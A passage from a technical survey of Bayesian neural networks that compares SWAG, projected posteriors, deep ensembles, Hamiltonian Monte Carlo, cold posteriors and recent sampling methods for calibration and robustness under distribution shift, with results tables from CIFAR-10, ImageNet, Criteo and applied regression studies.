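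SWAG needs less computation than methods that add carefully sized noise to each training step. It runs ordinary stochastic gradient descent with a high learning rate after the loss has levelled off, records the weights as it goes, and fits a normal distribution to them. The spread of that distribution therefore depends on the learning rate and batch size as well as on the posterior.

### The projected posterior

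A recent method identifies changes to the weights that don't affect predictions on the training data. It uses the linearised network from the Laplace section and collects the network's derivatives on all training examples in one large matrix. A weight change that this matrix maps to zero leaves all of the linearised network's training predictions unchanged. When there are far more weights than training examples, most directions in weight space have this property.

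The projected posterior is a normal distribution around the trained weights that varies only in these directions. If $P$ is the projection onto the directions that do affect training predictions, its covariance is

$$\Sigma = s^2 (I - P),$$

where $s^2$ is the prior variance. For a network with two weights and one training example whose derivatives are $(1, 0)$, the data fix the first weight and leave the second free. A new input with derivatives $(1, 0.1)$ has a margin variance of only $0.01\,s^2$, while one with derivatives $(0, 1)$ has the full $s^2$. Inputs that rely on the same weights as the training data keep their confidence, and inputs that rely on other weights lose it.

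Unlike mean-field inference, this captures every correlation between weights. Storing $P$ is impossible for a large network, but a sampling algorithm can avoid the need to store it. The algorithm draws a random vector, removes the part that would affect predictions on the first batch of data, does the same for the next batch, and cycles through the data set until the vector affects none of the predictions. When the weights greatly outnumber the training outputs, each round takes about as much computation as an epoch of training, and the algorithm needs about as much memory as a few copies of the weights. Since computation grows faster than the number of outputs, the method suits classifiers with few classes better than models that generate images.

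This method gives the exact posterior for an altered problem, in which the network is linear in its weights and the training outputs contain no noise. Because of the no-noise assumption, a network that has fitted its training labels with extreme confidence keeps that confidence on the training data, and the method changes almost nothing on new images that resemble them. On CIFAR-10, average confidence was 95% and accuracy was 89%, the same as for the original network. The method is designed to detect unfamiliar inputs and would still need a temperature to calibrate its confidence on familiar ones. VIKING, a later variational method, relaxes the no-noise assumption by fitting one variance for the weight directions that affect training predictions and another for the rest, but it is noticeably slower than IVON.

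### Deep ensembles, and whether they are Bayesian

A deep ensemble trains several networks, often five, from different random starting weights and averages their predicted probabilities. Storage and the computation for training and prediction grow in proportion to the number of networks, but the networks can be trained in parallel with existing code. Deep ensembles were introduced as a non-Bayesian alternative and have no explicit posterior.

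Wilson and Izmailov argue that a deep ensemble, which averages the predictions of separately trained networks, is a form of Bayesian model averaging, and often a better one than the methods called Bayesian. Bayesian model averaging integrates predictions over the posterior, so the chosen weight settings should represent the different predictions the posterior allows. Two settings near the same mode usually give nearly the same prediction, so the second adds little. Separately trained networks tend to end in different modes and to disagree more.

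One test used a one-dimensional regression problem small enough for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo to give a near-exact answer. An ensemble of 50 networks came closer to that answer than mean-field inference did, especially between clusters of data, where the mean-field result was extremely overconfident. Adding networks brought the ensemble closer, while drawing more samples from the mean-field distribution made almost no difference.

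Deep ensembles differ from methods that combine models to represent something no single model can. All members of a deep ensemble have the same architecture and training objective. As data accumulate and the posterior concentrates, the members should converge on one solution, as a Bayesian average would.

The argument against treating deep ensembles as Bayesian is that they may not sample each mode in proportion to its posterior probability. *Repulsive Deep Ensembles are Bayesian* (2021) notes that exploring several modes does not guarantee samples from the right distribution, and that this requires the noise in Langevin dynamics, which ensembles leave out. Suppose one mode holds 90% of the posterior probability and gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, while another holds 10% and gives it 0.40. The Bayesian average is 0.93. If random starts lead to each mode equally often, the ensemble's average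 tends to 0.70, and adding members doesn't correct the error. Each member also sits at the lowest-loss point of its mode, so the ensemble ignores the spread within the mode.

An ensemble's networks are not guaranteed to differ on every data set either. Yao and colleagues, who treat both ensembles and dropout as ways to avoid Bayesian inference, found that ensembles estimated uncertainty well when their members differed and poorly when training led them all to similar solutions. In the experiment with sparse data in the middle of the range, the ensemble's networks were varied, and its 95% intervals covered 84% of outcomes, close to the reference and well above dropout's 60%.

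Several researchers have tried to settle whether an ensemble is Bayesian, either by stating what it assumes or by changing it. *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective* (2021) lists assumptions under which an ensemble is an approximate Bayesian method and derives a simple way to process an ordinary ensemble's results, using normal distributions in place of single points. Wilson and Izmailov's MultiSWAG fits a SWAG distribution around each member. This takes no more training time than an ensemble, but they drew 20 networks from each distribution, so prediction takes 20 times as much computation.

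Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, describe deep ensembles and variational inference in one mathematical framework. Training usually searches for the single best point on a loss surface with many valleys. They instead search for the best distribution over points, which is a convex problem without false minima. If the objective contains only the average loss, each network follows its own gradient, as in an ordinary ensemble, and where it ends depends on where it started. Adding a term that penalises distance from a prior makes the networks spread out or interact, and the researchers proved that some such schemes converge to a well-defined optimum. On this account, ordinary ensembles and variational inference are related procedures with different objectives, and ordinary ensembles lack the term that would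 make their final distribution independent of the starting weights.

Whether ensembles are labelled Bayesian affects how people read the evidence. Ovadia and colleagues classed them as non-Bayesian, so a good result for ensembles in their tests counted against Bayesian methods. Wilson and Izmailov cite the same result in favour of Bayesian averaging. Both readings are consistent with the data. Under either reading, Dawid's theorem does not establish that an ensemble is calibrated, because the theorem requires the exact posterior as well as a correct model.

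## Does near-exact Bayesian inference make a network well calibrated?

A Bayesian neural network may give the wrong confidence because its approximation to the posterior is poor, or because even the exact posterior would predict badly with the chosen prior and likelihood. Researchers can't separate these causes by testing only approximations that need little computation, so they have sampled the posteriors of a few networks as accurately as they could, using far more computation than would be practical in a product. On familiar images, the predictions from these samples were better calibrated than those of an uncorrected ordinary network and about as well calibrated as those of methods that need much less computation. On corrupted images, they lost their advantage in accuracy and likelihood and did worse than most of those methods.

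### How Hamiltonian Monte Carlo works

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), the reference method in the small experiments of the previous section, borrows its procedure from physics. It treats the weights $w$ as the position of a particle that slides without friction over a landscape. The height of the landscape is $U(w)$, the negative log-posterior, so low ground means high posterior density. The sampler repeats four steps:

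1. Draw a random momentum $m$, with one standard normal number for each weight.
2. Simulate the slide in many small updates. In each one, the slope of $U$ changes the momentum, and the momentum moves the weights.
3. Compare the total energy $E = U(w) + \frac{1}{2}\lVert m \rVert^2$ at the start and at the end. Accept the new weights with probability

$$\min\big(1,\; e^{E_{\text{start}} - E_{\text{end}}}\big),$$

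and otherwise keep the old ones.

4. Save the current weights as a sample and return to step 1 with a new momentum.

A perfect simulation would conserve energy, and the sampler would accept every proposal. Real updates introduce errors because they have a finite size, and the acceptance test corrects for these errors. If they raise the energy by 1, the sampler accepts the proposal with probability 0.37. Given unlimited time, HMC visits each region of weight space in proportion to its posterior probability. But every small update needs the gradient over the whole training set, which takes about as much computation as an epoch of ordinary training. SGLD uses small batches instead and has no acceptance test.

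### The large HMC experiment

In *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?*, Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues (2021) used 512 of Google's TPU chips to run HMC on networks of practical size. They trained a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and a text network to classify IMDB film reviews as positive or negative.

On CIFAR-10, each sample took 70,248 updates and about an hour. Three runs, or chains, produced 290 samples each, and the researchers discarded the first 50 from each chain because the sampler was still moving away from its starting point. The three chains took about 61 million epochs in total, compared with 500 for an ordinary network and 25,000 for a deep ensemble of 50 networks.

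The researchers used no data augmentation for any method, because randomly changing the images leaves the likelihood without a clear meaning. They also replaced batch normalization, because it makes the output for one example depend on the others in its batch. The table compares the methods on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-10-C, which contains the same test images corrupted in 16 ways at five intensities.

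| Method | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Same predicted class as HMC | Accuracy, CIFAR-10-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6% | 94.0% (one chain against the other two) | 70.9% |
| SGLD | 89.3% | 91.5% | 78.8% |
| Deep ensemble of 50 | 88.5% | 91.5% | 77.0% |
| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5% | 88.8% | 75.4% |
| One ordinary network | 83.4% | 85.5% | 71.0% |

On familiar data, HMC had the best accuracy and likelihood on all three data sets, but its more accurate posterior did not give it a similar lead in calibration. The ordinary network had the worst ECE throughout, and the other methods were close together, though mean-field inference did particularly well on CIFAR-100. On CIFAR-10, the ordinary network was very overconfident, while all the others were somewhat underconfident. The ensemble and mean-field inference came closest to perfect calibration, even though mean-field inference matched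 HMC's predictions least well of the three approximations in the table.

The individual HMC samples were often badly overconfident. For some test images, the probability of the true class was near 1 in some samples and near 0 in others. Because the samples' predictions differ on such images, their average can still be calibrated.

The ordinary network that HMC outperformed was a weak baseline. It used neither data augmentation, one of the most useful techniques in ordinary training, nor temperature scaling, so its high ECE does not show that HMC would beat a corrected network. Its accuracy of 83.4% was also low for this architecture. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) reports 92.2% for an ordinary ResNet-20 trained with augmentation, batch normalization and the full training set, which is higher than HMC's accuracy.

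How close HMC came to the exact posterior is also uncertain. A standard convergence test compares the variation between chains with the variation within them. The two were similar for about 91% of the predicted probabilities on CIFAR-10 and 98% on IMDB, but the chains differed clearly for some weights. No test can rule out that every chain missed a region holding most of the posterior probability. HMC is still the most accurate method anyone has applied to networks of this kind, and the agreement between chains makes a large error in the average predictions unlikely.

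HMC's confidence also separated CIFAR-10 photographs from unfamiliar images slightly better than the ensemble's did. The probability that a CIFAR-10 photograph received higher confidence than an image of a house number was 0.88 for HMC and 0.85 for the ensemble. When the unfamiliar images were CIFAR-100 photographs, the probabilities were almost equal, at 0.857 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble.

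### Why corrupted images mislead the exact average

On CIFAR-10-C, HMC was about eight percentage points less accurate than SGLD and six less than the ensemble. It also had the worst likelihood of the methods, and at high corruption intensities a single ordinary network beat it on both accuracy and likelihood. The ECE results varied by type of corruption. The largest accuracy gap came from heavy pixelation, where HMC classified 44% of images correctly and an ordinary network 69%.

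A follow-up by Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, traced much of the problem to weights that the training data leave undetermined. The simplest case is a pixel that is always black, like those in the corners of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. A unit in the first layer computes

$$w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + b,$$

where the $x_i$ are pixel values and black is 0. If $x_1$ is 0 in every training image, then $w_1x_1$ is 0 whatever the value of $w_1$. The likelihood doesn't depend on $w_1$, so Bayes' rule leaves this weight with its prior distribution:

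$$p(w_1 \mid D) = p(w_1)$$

Ordinary training with weight decay instead pushes $w_1$ to 0, because the only part of its loss that depends on $w_1$ is the penalty on large weights, which is lowest there. If the pixel is nonzero at test time, it has no effect on the ordinary network's output, while each sampled network multiplies it by a random number.

One such pixel does little harm. If the prior has a standard deviation of 0.1, which the researchers used for MNIST, a pixel value of 1 typically changes the sum by about 0.1. But if the test image has noise with a standard deviation of 3 in 100 always-black pixels, the variance of their combined contribution is $100 \times 0.1^2 \times 3^2 = 9$. Every unit in the first layer then receives a random disturbance with a standard deviation of 3, whereas in the ordinary network these pixels contribute nothing.

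Averaging over many sampled networks does not remove the disturbance, because the units are nonlinear. A common type of unit outputs its sum if the sum is positive and 0 otherwise. Suppose the sum is −2 on the clean image, so the output is 0. With the disturbance, the sum is positive in about a quarter of the sampled networks, and the average output is 0.45. In models that are linear in their weights, the disturbances cancel and the average output equals that of the ordinary solution. A linearised Laplace approximation therefore avoids this particular failure.

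The same argument applies to any linear combination of inputs that is constant across the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, the data can determine the sum of their weights but not the difference, which keeps its prior spread. In a convolutional network, the combination must be constant across all patches of all training images, because each filter is applied to one patch at a time.

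To test this explanation, the researchers added noise to MNIST images along chosen directions. Along the 50 directions in which the training images vary least, noise severely reduced HMC's accuracy but hardly affected the ordinary network's. The two were about equally robust to noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation. This is strong evidence for the mechanism, which is also consistent with HMC being weak on noisy digits and most competitive on rotated, shifted and rescaled ones, where the constant combinations tend to stay constant.

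Very small training sets cause a similar problem because they leave more directions undetermined. With 50 training digits, HMC had an accuracy of 53.4%, compared with 66.4% for ordinary training. With 1,000 digits, both reached about 90%. In this experiment, HMC with a standard normal prior therefore did worse when data was scarce, which is a setting Bayesian methods are often said to suit.

The damage to calibration was less uniform than the damage to accuracy. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC with a small convolutional network had better average ECE and likelihood than a single ordinary network. When the corruption was severe, however, HMC did much worse than the ensemble on both measures. Under the heaviest pixelation and impulse noise, it also did worse than the ordinary network on both measures.

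Deep ensembles avoid the problem because each member is an ordinary trained network, in which weight decay has pushed the undetermined weights towards zero. SWAG and Monte Carlo dropout also stay close to an ordinary solution. These methods may therefore do well under shift because they approximate the exact posterior poorly, which makes it harder to claim that they work because they are Bayesian.

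The researchers' remedy was a different prior for the first layer, with covariance

$$\alpha\Sigma + \varepsilon I,$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the training inputs and $\varepsilon$ is small. In a direction where the inputs never vary, $\Sigma$ contributes nothing and the weights stay close to zero. On CIFAR-10, this was the only version of HMC that consistently matched the ensemble's likelihood and ECE under shift. It still did worse than an ordinary network when the contrast of the images changed. It also failed on a version of MNIST in which ten added pixels gave away the class during training but not in the test. There, the new prior lowered a fully connected network's accuracy from 90.8% to 87.0%, because it allows large weights on inputs that vary a lot, including misleading ones.

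### Cold posteriors

Another way to shrink the undetermined weights is to sharpen the whole posterior. A cold posterior raises the posterior density to a power above 1:

$$p_T(w \mid D) \propto \big(p(D \mid w)\,p(w)\big)^{1/T}, \qquad T < 1$$

Setting $T = 0.1$ has the same effect as counting every training example ten times and dividing the variance of a normal prior by ten. This $T$ changes the distribution over weights, whereas temperature scaling divides the logits of a trained network by a temperature. Lowering either temperature usually raises confidence. In MacKay's formula with a mean margin of 4, confidence rises from 0.81 to 0.96 if cooling to $T = 0.1$ cuts the margin's variance from 16 to 1.6.

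Using a stochastic-gradient sampler, Wenzel and colleagues got better results at temperatures below $T = 1$, although Bayesian theory says $T = 1$ should be best if the model is right. At $T = 1$, their ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 was about 88% accurate, which is worse than with ordinary training. Temperatures below 0.1 improved its accuracy, NLL, Brier score and ECE, and even at $T = 0.0001$ the average of the samples beat a single ordinary network. On IMDB reviews, the best temperatures were between about 0.01 and 0.2. They also found that many earlier papers had reported results from cold posteriors ($T < 1$), in at least one case because of a programming mistake.

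They first checked whether their sampler was at fault. On small artificial problems where $T = 1$ had to be optimal, the sampler agreed closely with HMC. Changing the batch size did not remove the effect, and extrapolating to an infinite number of samples did not make $T = 1$ competitive. They concluded that the model was probably at fault and suspected the prior in particular.

Izmailov and colleagues reran the published code and found that the effect on CIFAR-10 depended on data augmentation.

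| Normalization | Augmentation | Accuracy, $T=1$ | Accuracy, $T=0.1$ | NLL, $T=1$ | NLL, $T=0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batch | Yes | 87.5% | 91.1% | 0.376 | 0.282 |
| Batch | No | 86.9% | 85.2% | 0.401 | 0.479 |
| Filter response | Yes | 85.5% | 89.6% | 0.434 | 0.317 |
| Filter response | No | 84.3% | 80.8% | 0.471 | 0.574 |

Lowering the posterior temperature helped only when the training data were augmented, regardless of the network's normalization. This is plausibly because the network is trained on many altered copies of each photograph, while the likelihood counts each photograph as one observation. The posterior would then be too wide for the information in the data, and a lower temperature would compensate. Because the copies are not independent, theory does not determine how many extra observations they should count as.

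Augmentation can't explain the result on IMDB, because that experiment didn't use any. The rerun at $T = 1$ gave 85.5% accuracy, compared with 81% in the original paper, so that part of the effect did not replicate. With HMC on the same task, $T = 1$ had the best accuracy and likelihood of the temperatures tested, but slightly colder posteriors had a slightly better ECE.

Laurence Aitchison proposed in 2020 that cooling the posterior helps because of how training images are selected. Suppose a photograph enters the data set only if three annotators independently agree on its class. If each would say "cat" with probability $p$, the probability of a unanimous "cat" is $p^3$. The correct likelihood then counts the label three times, which is equivalent to a likelihood temperature of one third. This explanation is plausible for curated benchmarks, but it can't be the main cause of the large effect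 on CIFAR-10, because the images are equally curated with and without augmentation. The rerun compared only two temperatures, so mild cooling might still help on unaugmented images.

A related explanation is that the softmax likelihood, combined with a vague prior, allows for more label noise than a clean data set contains. Cooling the posterior then expresses the justified belief that the labels are nearly always right. Sommer and Rügamer (2026), who argue for sampling methods in *Position*, attribute much of the effect to augmentation and the choice of likelihood, and do not think the posterior is the wrong target.

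The question is still open for other models. *Dirichlet Scale Mixture Priors for Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026) cites a 2022 argument that the cold posterior effect depends on the architecture and doesn't always disappear without data augmentation. *Priors Matter* (2025) reports the effect in reinforcement learning, where a network learns from the results of its own actions. Across 50 runs at each of five temperatures in simple video games, performance was clearly better at lower temperatures.

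Under most of these explanations, developers who use augmentation, as nearly everyone does with images, can no longer rely on the theoretical promise of calibration at $T = 1$. They have to choose the posterior temperature using held-out data, as in temperature scaling.

### How much the prior matters

The evidence about priors looks contradictory. Wenzel and colleagues drew random ResNet-20 weights from a standard normal prior and found that a typical draw gave high probability to the same few classes for every image, which is an unreasonable belief to hold before seeing any data. No prior variance they tried removed the cold posterior effect, which grew stronger in deeper and wider networks.

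In the HMC experiments, by contrast, the prior hardly mattered on familiar data. Every prior variance that Izmailov and colleagues tried gave better results than ordinary training, and changing the shape of the prior had little effect on IMDB:

| Prior | Accuracy | ECE | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 86.6% | 0.029 | 0.311 |
| Mixture of two normals | 86.3% | 0.025 | 0.317 |
| Logistic | 86.9% | 0.024 | 0.304 |

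Both findings can be true, because training can make an absurd prior harmless if the data correct it wherever predictions depend on it. The data mostly do this for familiar images. Predictions on corrupted images also depend on directions in which the data never corrected the prior, so the choice of prior can change results by tens of percentage points. Good calibration on a familiar test set is therefore weak evidence that a prior is adequate under shift. Heavier-tailed priors did not solve the problem in the follow-up study, where none of the standard families matched ordinary training on all the corrupted digits.

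### Sampling larger networks in 2025 and 2026

Recent methods sample with much less computation by giving up HMC's exactness. They usually start from an ensemble of ordinary trained networks and run a short chain from each. Sommer and Rügamer report that, from a good starting point, sampling now takes about as long as the initial training, whereas older methods took 10 or 100 times longer. The results they survey cover models with 11 million to 218 million sampled weights.

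| Model | Sampled weights | Task | Baseline | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11.2 million | CIFAR-10 | Deep ensemble: NLL 0.30, accuracy 90% | NLL 0.26, accuracy 91% |
| Vision Transformer | 22 million | Imagenette (ten ImageNet classes) | Deep ensemble: NLL 0.99, accuracy 77% | NLL 0.77, accuracy 77% |
| Wide convolutional network | 73 million | CIFAR-10 | Weight averaging: NLL 0.56, calibration error 0.014 | NLL 0.31, calibration error 0.005 |
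| Llama 3 language model | 218 million of 8 billion | Detecting unfamiliar text | Ordinary training: score 0.80, loss on English 4.20 | Score 0.95, loss on English 4.40 |

Weight averaging, the baseline in the third row, combines weights from late in training into one network. The score in the last row is the probability of ranking a familiar and an unfamiliar text correctly. In that experiment, better detection of unfamiliar text came with slightly worse predictions on English.

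Two of the rows show substantial gains in likelihood, but only the third includes calibration error, and its baseline was already well calibrated. None of the baselines is a temperature-scaled network. The first two rows come from Sommer's own research, and the first result is fragile. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (2026), which tests the same sampler, also gives an accuracy of 88.6% and an NLL of 0.355 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. The two sets of figures for this sampler differ by more than its reported lead over the ensemble.

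The sampler in the third row comes from Paulin, Whalley and colleagues (2024), *Sampling from Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors with Symmetric Minibatch Splitting Langevin Dynamics*. It uses one small batch per update and goes through all the batches in random order, then in the reverse of that order, so that much of the error from using batches cancels. In tests on images of clothing, faces and chest X-rays, it gave significantly better calibration than ordinary training or weight averaging. It explores the areas around individual modes and doesn't try to cover the whole posterior.

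These studies therefore address a different question from the HMC experiments. They show that sampling around several good solutions can improve predictions, but they can't show what the exact posterior of a large network would predict. Sommer and Rügamer acknowledge that nobody can guarantee convergence at this scale. *Microcanonical Langevin Ensembles* (2025) notes that even a self-tuning version of HMC doesn't sufficiently explore the many modes of these posteriors.

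Staying close to ordinary solutions may even help under shift, since short chains have little time to spread the undetermined weights to the full width of the prior. The survey's table contains no results on corrupted images, so it does not test this. Sommer and Rügamer also say prediction can still take up to 1,000 times as long as with a single network, even when ten processors share the work.

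## Do affordable Bayesian methods beat deterministic networks in practice?

Deep ensembles usually beat deterministic networks, especially under distribution shift. The evidence for Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference is weaker. Both often beat a network that hasn't been recalibrated, but so does temperature scaling, a recalibration method that needs far less computation. Few studies compare either method with a recalibrated network. The case for affordable Bayesian methods therefore depends partly on whether ensembles count as Bayesian, which researchers dispute.

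### The 2019 benchmark

In the best-known comparison, Ovadia and colleagues at Google tested seven ways of getting probabilities from a network: an ordinary network, the same network with temperature scaling, Monte Carlo dropout, mean-field variational inference, dropout in the last layer only, variational inference in the last layer only, and an ensemble of ten networks. Except on ImageNet, they tuned each method's training settings separately for the best likelihood on held-out data.

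For images, they used a 20-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer one on ImageNet. They tested both on 80 corrupted versions of the test images, covering 16 kinds of damage at five intensities. They fitted the temperature only on undamaged images, as a developer who can't foresee the shift would have to.

With little or no corruption, most methods had a low ECE and the differences were small. The table gives the median and upper quartile over the 80 corrupted versions, so the upper quartile reflects the harder ones. The Brier score here covers all classes and uses a different scale from the yes-or-no version used earlier.

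| Method | ECE, CIFAR-10 (median / upper quartile) | ECE, ImageNet (median / upper quartile) | Brier score, CIFAR-10 (median) | Brier score, ImageNet (median) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 / 0.288 | 0.102 / 0.164 | 0.425 | 0.733 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 / 0.180 | 0.072 / 0.129 | 0.392 | 0.726 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.034 / 0.174 | 0.043 / 0.109 | 0.349 | 0.754 |
| Variational inference | 0.064 / 0.187 | no result | 0.363 | no result |
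| Last-layer dropout | 0.136 / 0.292 | 0.071 / 0.123 | 0.416 | 0.723 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.135 / 0.275 | 0.106 / 0.148 | 0.431 | 0.766 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 / 0.110 | 0.032 / 0.053 | 0.299 | 0.667 |

On CIFAR-10, temperature scaling removed about 60% of the ordinary network's ECE at the median but less than 40% at the upper quartile. The ensemble removed 71% at the median and 62% at the upper quartile. At the lower quartile, temperature scaling did better, with an ECE of 0.022 compared with the ensemble's 0.031. As the damage to the images grows, the ensemble's members tend to disagree more, while the fitted temperature stays the same.

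Ovadia and colleagues concluded that methods that account for epistemic uncertainty significantly outperform temperature scaling as shift increases. Their ECE figures clearly support this only for the ensemble. Dropout did modestly better than temperature scaling on ImageNet, but almost no better at the upper quartile on CIFAR-10. Variational inference had a slightly higher ECE than temperature scaling at all three quartiles on CIFAR-10.

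The ranking changes again under the Brier score. On CIFAR-10, variational inference had a better median Brier score than temperature scaling, despite its higher ECE. On ImageNet, dropout had less than half the ordinary network's ECE but a worse Brier score, so its probabilities were less useful overall even though its confidence matched its accuracy better. The ensemble had the best Brier score on both data sets, and only dropout on CIFAR-10 had a lower median ECE.

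Ten networks contain ten times as many weights as one, so the ensemble's lead might have come from size alone. To check this, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the ordinary and dropout networks. The wider networks were no more accurate or better calibrated under medium and heavy damage. Doubling the filters makes a typical convolutional layer only about four times as large, so the wider networks were still smaller than the ensemble. Even so, one would expect at least some improvement if size were the main cause.

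Ovadia and colleagues tried ensembles of up to 50 networks and found that about five gave most of the gain.

### Variational inference beyond small images

Variational inference did best on MNIST, the simplest data set in the benchmark. It had the lowest accuracy of all the methods on the ordinary test digits, but the best Brier score by a wide margin on rotated or shifted digits. It was less confident overall and much less often confidently wrong.

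That result didn't carry over to larger tasks. To make variational inference work on CIFAR-10, the researchers applied it to only one layer in each block of the ResNet, removed batch normalization, changed the activation function and carefully tuned the starting values. The network in the table therefore differs from the others in more than how it treats the weights. The researchers report no ImageNet result for full variational inference, which they describe as difficult to get working on ImageNet and with LSTMs, an older type of network for text.

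The largest failure was on advertising data from Criteo, where the task is to predict whether someone will click on an advertisement. The training set had 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features. To imitate categories that appear and disappear over time, the researchers replaced categorical values with random ones at a chosen rate.

| Method | ECE (median) | NLL (median) | Brier score (median) |
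|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.097 | 0.788 | 0.385 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.113 | 0.829 | 0.391 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.085 | 0.577 | 0.373 |
| Variational inference | 0.254 | 7.479 | 0.512 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.100 | 0.552 | 0.366 |

About a quarter of the examples are clicks, so a constant forecast of 25% would have an NLL of about 0.56 and a Brier score of about 0.375. At the median level of shift, the ordinary network did worse than that forecast, and even the ensemble barely beat it. The variational network had the same scores at every quartile, and those scores would be expected from a network that predicts "no click" with near certainty for every input.

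Temperature scaling made the ordinary network worse on all three measures, possibly because the network was trained for only one pass through the data and had little chance to become overconfident. The best temperature on familiar data may then have been below 1, which raises confidence and does harm once the data shift.

The ensemble's NLL was far lower than the ordinary network's, but its ECE was no better. An ensemble can avoid the most extreme mistakes, which weigh heavily in the NLL, without narrowing the average gap between confidence and accuracy. Dropout had the lowest ECE, and it also overtook the ensemble on the Brier score once more than 60% of the categorical values were random.

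For text, the researchers trained an LSTM to classify messages from ten online discussion groups, then tested it on messages from those groups and ten others. The ensemble gave the best trade-off between confidence and accuracy. Both last-layer methods gave more confident wrong answers than the ordinary network, and neither had consistently beaten it on images. These results suggest that much of the useful disagreement comes from the earlier layers.

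### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Recent comparisons come mostly from applied fields, and three of the four below concern regression. *Bayesian Neural Networks versus Deep Ensembles for Uncertainty Quantification* (Farris, Artrith and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that predict the energies of atomic structures, which otherwise require slow quantum-mechanical calculations. The data were 7,815 structures of titanium dioxide and 7,165 small organic molecules. The two variational networks were a mean-field one and a "radial" one, in which the sizes of the random changes to different weights are linked.

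Cars with powerful chips could provide computing capacity to nearby users. In *Beyond Car Sharing*, Lobato, Achir and Viana (2026) forecast how much capacity the cars around a mobile-phone base station would provide one second later. They simulated this capacity from a week of taxi movements in Beijing and trained a separate network for each of 45 base stations.

The third regression task is predicting the Curie temperature, above which a material loses its permanent magnetism. *Modelling magnetic material properties with uncertainty-aware neural networks* (Wager, Moustafa and colleagues, 2026) compares Monte Carlo dropout with two methods that are not neural networks, a Gaussian process and a collection of random forests. The only classification study, *BMDS-Net* (Zhou, Xiang and colleagues, 2026), uses a network with a variational last layer to mark tumour regions point by point in brain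 scans.

In the table, interval calibration error is the typical gap between how often intervals should contain the outcome and how often they do. The exact formula differs between studies, so the numbers are comparable only within a row. Lower values are better throughout, and the NLL can be negative for continuous outcomes.

| Task | Baseline | Metric | Bayesian result | Baseline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
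| Titanium dioxide energies, all data | Ensemble of 5 | Interval calibration error | Radial 0.06, mean-field 0.13 | 0.10 |
| | | NLL | Radial −2.2, mean-field −2.9 | −4.2 |
| Titanium dioxide energies, 20% of data | Ensemble of 5 | Interval calibration error | Radial 0.05, mean-field 0.27 | 0.20 |
| | | NLL | Radial 58, mean-field −0.5 | −3.3 |
| Organic molecule energies | Ensemble of 5 | Interval calibration error | Radial 0.25, mean-field 0.15 | 0.14 |
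| | | NLL | Radial 1.5, mean-field −1.7 | −4.3 |
| Vehicle computing capacity | Ensemble; dropout | Error of 95% intervals, in points | 0.79 | 3.11; 4.03 |
| | | Average error over four levels, in points | 13.2 | 18.0; 19.8 |
| Curie temperature | Gaussian process; random forests | Interval calibration error | Dropout 0.039 | 0.099; 0.254 |
| Brain tumour regions | One network; ensemble of 3 | ECE | 0.0037 | 0.0152; 0.0035 |

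The radial network trained on 20% of the titanium dioxide data had the best calibration error in its group but by far the worst NLL, at 58. Farris and colleagues attribute this NLL to large outliers for which the network predicted very little uncertainty. A calibration error based on coverage depends only on whether each outcome falls inside its interval, so an outcome 30 standard deviations from the prediction counts the same as one three away. In the NLL, the error term is 450 for the first and 4.5 for the second. A chemist who chose this network for its calibration would get good intervals for most structures but far too narrow ones for a few.

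The radial network's advantage also depended on what the researchers trained it to predict. The titanium dioxide networks in the table learned atomic forces as well as energies. When the researchers trained on energies alone with all the data, the radial network's calibration error rose from 0.06 to 0.19, while the ensemble's fell from 0.10 to 0.05. On the organic molecules, the ensemble's uncertainty estimates were also much better at identifying bad predictions. Of the quarter of molecules with the highest estimated uncertainty, 53% were among the quarter with the largest errors, compared with 33 to 35% for the variational networks. The variational networks had slightly smaller root-mean-square errors in energy, however.

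### Are the comparisons fair?

A fair test would include a deterministic network whose confidence has been corrected on held-out data. In regression, such a network can predict a mean and a variance, and the developer can then scale all its intervals by one fitted factor. None of the four recent studies reports such a baseline.

In the vehicle study, Lobato and colleagues fitted a temperature for their Bayesian network on a validation day. They tuned it for the 95% interval, the same level at which they report the error of 0.79 points. They don't say whether they corrected the ensemble and the dropout network in the same way. Those two were underconfident, with 95% intervals that contained the outcome 98.1% and 99.0% of the time. Narrowing the intervals by a single factor could have removed much of their error.

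The Bayesian network was much less accurate at other levels. Its average error over the 50%, 80%, 90% and 95% intervals was 13.2 points. That was still the lowest of the three methods, but the intervals below 95% must have been off by roughly 17 points on average. The network's forecasts were too confident for base stations with steady traffic and too cautious for those with volatile traffic, and the researchers note that a single temperature can't correct both. Its 95% intervals were slightly narrower than the ensemble's, but the ensemble's point forecasts were better, with a median error of 20 units of capacity against 36.

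In the magnetic-materials study, dropout may have contributed little to the good calibration. The network predicted both a mean and a noise level for each material, and Wager and colleagues measured the calibration of each source of uncertainty separately. The calibration error was 0.055 with the predicted noise alone, 0.256 with the spread from dropout alone, and 0.039 with both. A deterministic network can also predict a noise level, so a deterministic baseline, which the study lacked, might have come close to the Bayesian result. The random forests were at a disadvantage because their uncertainty estimates included only the spread between models and no noise level. The dropout network was also the least accurate of the three methods, with an average error of 96 K, compared with 76 to 79 K for the other two.

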